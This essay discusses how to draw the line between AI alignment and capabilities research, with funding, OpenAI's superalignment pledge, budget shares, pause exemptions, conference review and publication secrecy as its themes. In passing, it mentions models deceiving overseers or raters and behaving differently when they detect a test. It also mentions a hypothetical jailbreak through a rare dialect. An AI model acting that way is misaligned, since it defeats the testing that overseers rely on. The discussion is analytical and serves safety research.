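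Most of the LTFF's remaining money, about $2.8 million, will go to its existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. Evaluators there rank projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to trust and how much. A funder who fears spillover can follow evaluators who share that fear, and another can follow those who think frontier research is necessary. If both want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For a $100,000 project, a funder giving away $3 million would pay $75,000 and one giving away $1 million would pay $25,000.

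This lets funders cooperate without agreeing on a definition of alignment research. Its weakness is that one funder can support a project even if nine others think it would do more harm than good, and the spillovers affect everyone.

Relying on judgement also favours people the grantmakers know. A commenter on the LTFF's announcement expected many recipients to be their friends or former colleagues, because the field is small. Ngo had raised a related worry about rewarding applicants for holding the right beliefs. Written rules reduce this problem but create another. Ren and colleagues suspect that researchers describe their projects in whatever terms appeal to grantmakers.

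### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Companies control far more computing power than any of these funds can buy. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to "superalignment", its name for aligning AI systems much more intelligent than people.

OpenAI's promise covered 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which could be a much smaller share of what it used over the next four years. Suppose it had secured 100 units by then and went on to use 1,000. It could keep its promise with 20 units, or 2% of what it used. It could also provide 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last, which would satisfy the wording but leave the researchers with very little until the final year.

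To check the pledge, people would also have to know what counted as superalignment. OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT, which suggests that ordinary RLHF shouldn't count. But the team's main goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which could probably do other kinds of research too. OpenAI could have met the target without changing its plans by counting part of the cost of training its next large model as superalignment, on the grounds that the model would help alignment researchers.

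The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests and never came close to providing 20%. One of these sources said the company had never settled how to calculate the figure. Outsiders can't verify this without OpenAI's records, and even with them, a pledge without a method of calculation would be difficult to enforce.

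### One third of what?

In 2023, and again in the journal Science in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other researchers asked major technology companies and public funders to raise spending on safety and ethical use to at least a third of their AI research budgets. The problems they listed included oversight, honesty, robustness, interpretability and testing for dangerous abilities. This list covers more than alignment and settles some of the doubtful cases, but it leaves open how much of a company's RLHF work should count, since the same training can make a model more honest and more attractive to customers.

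Consider an invented laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on research, including computing power, and employs 500 researchers.

| Activity | Spending | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining larger models | $600 million | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code | $150 million | 100 |
| RLHF | $100 million | 80 |
| Making models cheaper to run | $50 million | 50 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | $40 million | 60 |
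| Interpretability | $30 million | 50 |
| Scalable oversight and AI control | $30 million | 60 |

The laboratory's share of safety research depends on how many of these activities it includes.

| What counts as safety research | Share of spending | Share of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight and AI control | 3% | 12% |
| The same, plus interpretability | 6% | 22% |
| The same, plus tests for dangerous abilities | 10% | 34% |
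| The same, plus RLHF | 20% | 50% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning on mathematics and code | 35% | 70% |

Someone who thinks of alignment as task reliability could defend the last row, absurd as it looks, because training a model on code makes it better at what its developers want. Under that definition, the laboratory already spends more than a third of its budget on alignment. If it instead counts only the rows down to tests for dangerous abilities, it must move another $233 million a year into alignment to reach a third. If it also counts RLHF, it must move $133 million.

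Measuring by staff makes the target much easier to reach, because pretraining uses a lot of computing power and relatively few people. This laboratory would meet the target with 34% of its researchers working on activities that receive 10% of its money. Bengio and his co-authors asked for a share of the budget, which is the better measure when safety researchers are short of computing power.

A company could also count only part of its RLHF spending as safety. If a tenth of the $100 million went to studying how models mislead their raters, that $10 million would count under Christiano's criterion, and the safety share would be 11%. The company would have to classify individual projects, which takes more work and could let it label too many of them as safety. An outside auditor could limit such overcounting by agreeing on a list of qualifying projects with the company before the year begins.

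### Counting people and papers

Estimates for the whole field have the same problem. In Science, Bengio and his co-authors put safety's share of AI publications at 1% to 3%. *Focus areas*, an undated page from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, compares fewer than 1,000 people working on safety and related policy with at least tens of thousands advancing capabilities. Safety's share of these people would be just under 5% at most if there were 20,000 capabilities researchers, and about 1% if there were 90,000.

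The comparison includes policy staff on the safety side, so it isn't a measure of technical alignment research. The capabilities side may be too large, since Ngo argues that most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities. Suppose that 15,000 of the 20,000 capabilities researchers work on narrow applications, such as sorting invoices. Without them, 1,000 safety researchers would make up a sixth of the remaining 6,000 people, although neither the size of the safety field nor the number of people working on the most dangerous systems would have changed.

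An estimate of this kind is still useful for following a trend, if whoever makes it uses the same rule every year. It is much less useful for deciding whether safety gets enough money and computing power. A field could have plenty of papers on image classifiers that cope with blurred pictures and almost none on models that deceive their overseers. Papers also differ enormously in cost, so safety's share of publications is a poor measure of its share of computing power.

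### What would a pause leave running?

Researchers seeking money want funders to see their work as safety research, and under a limit on capabilities research, a company would want regulators to see its work that way too. The laboratory in the example could continue $30 million of its annual research under a pause that exempted only scalable oversight and AI control. If regulators accepted the broadest definition, it could continue $350 million, including the reinforcement learning that makes its models better at writing code.

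RLHF and many other safety methods are forms of training, so a company that paused all training of its best models, with no exemption for safety work, would also stop using these methods on them. Researchers could still study the finished models, and theorists could carry on much as before. When OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, the effect on safety research therefore depended on which experiments needed new training and which could use existing models.

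Amodei's case for slowing capabilities relies on research with existing models. A slowdown would defeat much of its purpose if it also cut off safety researchers' access to those models or to the computing power for experiments on them.

Regulators could limit the computing power anyone may use in a single training run instead of judging researchers' aims. They can measure computing power more easily than they can tell alignment research from capabilities research. But such a limit would block a safety experiment that needs a large run and allow a small experiment that discovers a much more efficient training method. That discovery might advance capabilities more than the large run would have.

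MIRI wants to go further than a slowdown. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes MIRI's view that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until people have solved the alignment problem. The quoted statement includes no exemption for alignment research, although the pause could end only if some of that research continued. It also leaves unclear whether training a small model to study deception would count as AI development.

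Großmann objects to the idea that people could solve alignment once and then resume. He argues that there is no fixed target, because human values conflict and change, and AI systems may change them further. Even with a fixed target, he argues, nobody can generally guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation. He cites a proof that checking an alignment property for every possible input is computationally very hard for simple neural networks, and impossible in general for systems that can carry out any computation. Systems that behave well individually may also do harm together, for instance by competing.

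These are reasons not to require a perfect guarantee before ending a pause, but they don't rule out a less demanding condition. Großmann acknowledges that the proofs concern the worst case and that particular systems or properties may be much easier to check. Governments could agree on how much risk to accept and what evidence a developer must provide, then restore the pause if later systems failed to meet the standard.

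Großmann also warns against deciding afterwards what people intended, because almost any bad result can then count as misalignment. He would judge a system against a target fixed in advance. Defining exemptions in advance would also help. If a treaty let companies continue "safety research" without defining the term, each company could apply the label to whatever it had already done. A published list of permitted experiments, with limits on the models and computing power they use, would be easier to enforce, but somebody would have to revise it as researchers found new methods.

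## How does the boundary affect how research is reviewed and published?

Most conference reviewers never have to decide whether a paper is alignment or capabilities research, because the same conference accepts both. The question comes up when a conference has a separate alignment track, and when reviewers decide how much evidence to demand.

### What AAAI asks of alignment papers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has had a separate alignment track at its annual conference since at least 2025. In its call for the February 2027 conference, AAAI (2026) wants alignment problems to be treated as fundamental questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". It won't transfer papers between the main track and the alignment track, so authors must classify their own work. A paper on training from human ratings could reasonably fit either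 track.

Reviewers on the alignment track apply five criteria:

- whether the paper addresses a central problem in developing safe AI aligned with human values
- whether it engages with earlier alignment research
- whether its method or analysis is new
- whether its evaluation shows that it helps people achieve or understand alignment
- whether it contributes a rigorous study, dataset, benchmark or tool that others can build on

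None of the five is about capability spillover, so a method that made a model much better at mathematics and slightly easier to supervise could do well on all of them.

The scope has changed slightly since the previous call. AAAI (2025) included research on systems that "work well in new or adversarial environments", which could cover a program that recognises road signs in fog. In the newer call, the systems have to maintain "important alignment and/or safety properties" there, so research that only improves performance fits less easily. AAAI also added the question of whether an evaluation measures what it is meant to, the problem that Ren and colleagues found in safety benchmarks.

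### Evidence that something won't happen

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University argues that alignment papers need different evidence from other AI papers. Capabilities researchers show that a system can do something, but alignment researchers have to show that a system won't do something, even when people try to make it. They also have to show that the worst outcome stays within some limit, whereas most AI research reports average performance. A paper can meet one of these demands and miss the other, for instance if the researchers attack a model in many ways but report only the average result.

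Two models can get the same safety score but differ in ways that only their failures show. Suppose researchers give each model 1,000 dangerous requests, and both refuse 999. Both score 99.9%, which would be excellent on a mathematics test. One model's failure is a vague, useless answer. The other model gives complete instructions for a weapon because the request is in a rare dialect. Anyone who discovers this can use the dialect again, so the second model may fail almost every time against a determined attacker.

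Even a perfect score would leave a lot of doubt. If a model fails at random with probability p, its chance of passing n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails 0.3% of the time would still pass all of 1,000 tests about 5% of the time. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence, researchers would need about three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way when it detected a test.

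Navaie cites the aviation target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, but only as an analogy, because alignment researchers have no stable failure statistics to calculate such a number. Navaie therefore proposes making safety claims easy for outsiders to check and challenge, without certifying that any system is safe.

### A code for safety claims

Navaie proposes eight principles. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance and release their code, data and models. They would report failures and conflicts of interest, match their claims to their evidence, and have an independent team try to break any major result. They would also maintain their materials so that others can use them, publish the results of hostile reviews, and keep an up-to-date list of what they don't know. In one table, the eighth principle is to expose bias and label speculation,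 but in the scoring guide it is to explain which decisions the results can support.

The requirements depend on what a paper claims. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Debate might help people supervise stronger models | Label conjectures, list unknowns, disclose conflicts of interest |
| Research | Judges who watch a debate give more accurate answers | An analysis plan, all results including failures, materials for replication |
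| Safety | Debate reduces the risk of deception | Independent replication or hostile testing, a report on attempted attacks, an audit of uncertainty |
| Deployment | Debate makes this model safe enough to release | All eight principles, except where a documented danger justifies withholding something |

This approach avoids much of the dispute over labels because it sorts claims instead of projects. Reviewers of "Let's Verify Step by Step" wouldn't need to decide whether process supervision is alignment research. They could accept ordinary evidence that it helps pick correct answers more often, and require stronger evidence that it makes models safer, a claim Lightman and colleagues supported only with arguments.

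Authors could avoid the stricter tests by presenting a safety claim as a research claim. Navaie suggests using a lottery to choose some claims for independent checks, but it would include only safety and deployment claims. Reviewers would still have to check that authors had chosen the right category.

There is little evidence that current papers fall short. Navaie scored ten alignment papers for a pilot study and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations seriously. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but all four were about attacks or robustness, so such tests were their subject. With only ten papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. The pilot also had no capabilities papers for comparison, so it doesn't show that alignment researchers are less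 careful than others.

A second audit scored eight influential papers, including the one on InstructGPT, from 0 to 2 on each principle. The published averages for independent verification are between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four groups of papers, although Navaie says it scored near zero in every group. Full reporting and uncertainty accounting scored zero throughout. A second person checked only three of the papers. Navaie describes the code as a proposal that nobody has yet shown to improve research.

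A laboratory that adopted the code alone would also have to pay for extra checks that its competitors could skip. Navaie therefore suggests that conferences require the stricter tests for acceptance, and that funders spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims.

### Should each kind of alignment have its own reviewers?

Jha and colleagues recommend that major conferences divide alignment into subareas, each with its own submission track and reviewers. They also want authors to state what they are trying to align and what it should match. People use "alignment" for task reliability, social benefit and avoiding an AI takeover, so a reviewer who has one of these in mind may reject a good paper about another.

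They make the recommendation cautiously. They don't want conferences to treat their three ideals as the only ones, because some researchers see alignment as something people and AI systems do together, and others reject imposing it on AI at all. Permanent tracks could also preserve divisions that later prove unhelpful.

Jha and colleagues cite *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) as evidence that separate areas of expertise exist. Roytburg and Miller compare AI safety, which they associate with controlling powerful systems, with AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as bias. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on either subject. Based on the keywords, 2,874 of these were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about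 ethics, and 609 were mixed.

Jha and colleagues describe this as a study of citations, but it measures who wrote papers together. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed on one side. The share was 73.5% for collaborations involving safety researchers and 68.2% for those involving ethics researchers. (The overall share is higher because a collaboration between the two sides counts against each of them but only once in the total.)

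These figures depend on how the study sorted authors. The 83.1% must come from a looser rule than the study's strict definition of a "pure" author. Under the strict definition, two co-authors can never be pure on opposite sides, because a joint paper counts towards both authors' labels. The choice of rule could matter a lot, since 51% of the authors in the network were mixed under the strict definition.

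Other results suggest a real but smaller divide. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could reach one another within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. They also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two sides. But the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so the network's dependence on a few people is mostly unrelated to the divide.

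Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence, but they accept that co-authorship doesn't capture every exchange of ideas. For example, a safety researcher might read and cite ethics papers every week without writing one with an ethics researcher. The study also doesn't cover the division between alignment and capabilities researchers, because they selected only papers on safety or ethics.

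Roytburg and Miller want joint tracks and mixed review panels rather than separate reviewers. Jha and colleagues call these plans for unification premature because a map of collaborations can't show whether the two groups' aims conflict. This is correct, but the map also can't show that separate reviewers would make better decisions.

If a paper presents a method that halves a model's hallucinations, a specialist in reliability can tell whether the experiments are sound. A specialist in takeover risk is more likely to ask whether the model also became better at understanding its own situation. If these specialists were in separate reviewer pools, the authors could choose a track where nobody would ask about this. A conference could take most reviewers from the paper's own subfield and one from another, which would keep the expertise and make side effects harder to miss.

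AAAI puts every sense of alignment in one track but gives authors 22 keywords, ranging from "AI Control and Monitoring" to "Participation". The track's chairs could use these to assign suitable reviewers without creating more tracks. Asking authors to state what they want to align, and to what, would take even less effort.

### Writing for machine-learning reviewers

Reviewers may also misjudge a paper because they don't share its concepts. Ngo argued in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (February 2026) that alignment researchers had tried too hard to express their ideas in the terms of mainstream machine learning. By "ontology" he means the concepts a field uses to describe its subject. For example, machine-learning researchers used to assume that people would set an AI's goals through its reward function, so the idea of giving it instructions in ordinary language, which language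 models later made commonplace, didn't fit.

Before then, Ngo says, translation was slow and unrewarding. Machine-learning researchers raised objections that seemed petty to alignment researchers, and adapting a concept could confuse the people who invented it. He gives goal misgeneralization as one example. He now values his own paper on alignment from a deep learning perspective much less, because its main aim was such translation. His impression is that Open Philanthropy and others, including his past self, pushed hard for engagement with machine learning, which he calls "a significant mistake".

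He concedes that machine-learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise and better grounded in existing work. He is also less sure about Owain Evans's research on "out-of-context reasoning", where the translation seems to have led to interesting experiments.

*The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* drew mixed replies. Ngo had criticised OpenAI's research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, for staying within machine-learning concepts. One commenter recalled that the project was meant to help machine-learning researchers contribute to alignment, and agreed that it hadn't done so. Ngo praises people who instead study models in terms of "personas", but one reply called such ideas unfalsifiable and considered typical safety work at AI companies more useful.

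Another commenter worried that Ngo's division of the safety community into camps would polarise it, and didn't think researchers should have to settle what "alignment" means before using a concept such as scheming. Someone who was applying ideas about embodied cognition to alignment said that few people understood both subjects and that, without translation, projects had stopped "dead" because they had no way to reach an audience. None of the replies addressed Ngo's claim about funders, which rests on his recollection, though he was one of the people who did the pushing.

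Ngo has examples, but he can't know what researchers would have achieved without the translation. Goal misgeneralization is also some evidence against his view. The concept may have faults, but Langosco and colleagues could turn it into an experiment on CoinRun, and other researchers could later test a remedy on the same game. Ngo's advice makes more sense for new ideas than for finished papers. A hostile reader may lead researchers to abandon a half-formed idea, but reviewers need a claim definite enough to test. An alignment track like AAAI's reduces the need for translation, because its reviewers judge how well a paper engages with alignment research and should already know the field's terms.

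### Publishing results that could speed up capabilities

Some safety researchers would rather not publish everything. Once they publish a result, they can't take it back or control who uses it. H3's designers, for example, drew on Anthropic's interpretability research. Capabilities researchers may also be best placed to exploit a general finding, because they are more numerous and have more computing power.

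In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its results secret by default. Anthropic said in 2023 that it mostly didn't publish research that made models better at tasks in general. Following that rule requires someone to classify each result before it is published. Process supervision would be hard to classify because it was meant for safety but also improved performance.

One argument for openness is that secret safety research is hard to check. Navaie argues that hidden code and data conceal mistakes, which is especially dangerous if a model might be deceiving its testers. Companies' confidentiality rules already cover the most capable systems. Secrecy also prevents other safety researchers from using a result, and a company could call a finding dangerous mainly to keep it from competitors.

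Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure. They suit dangerous materials, such as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, better than general ideas.

| Level | Prompts that defeat safeguards | A general insight into how networks learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone can check them or use them | Anyone can check it or use it |
| Public with parts removed | Readers learn how often the prompts work but don't see them | There may be little to remove, because the idea itself is what helps capabilities |
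| Shared with vetted outsiders | Testers can confirm the problem | Other safety groups benefit, as long as nobody leaks it |
| Delayed | Researchers publish after developers fix the problem | There is no obvious fix to wait for |

To explain the levels, Navaie points out that drug companies publish their trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they make the drug. This works when the evidence can be published without the method. But to prove that a new way of training networks is safer, a researcher may have to describe it in enough detail for others to use.

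Sharing a general insight with vetted groups also becomes riskier as the number of groups grows. If 20 groups each have a 3% chance of leaking it within a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one group leaks it is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Sharing it with only five groups would reduce the chance to about 14%, but fewer people could check or build on the work.

Navaie would leave each decision to a committee that includes the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. The committee would have to record who might misuse the material, how much harm they could do, whether precautions would help, which level applies, and when to reconsider. If any of these five items were missing, it shouldn't approve the restriction, so the default is to publish, whereas MIRI's default was secrecy. The committee would publish a notice of its decision with its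 members' names. Anyone could challenge the restriction, and at least half of the committee hearing the challenge would be new.

This procedure would make it harder to hide embarrassing results behind claims of danger. But its questions are about misuse, and an engineer who uses a safety finding to build a faster network isn't misusing it in the ordinary sense. To account for capability spillover, the committee would also need to estimate how much sooner developers could build more capable systems with the result, and how much safety research would lose without it.
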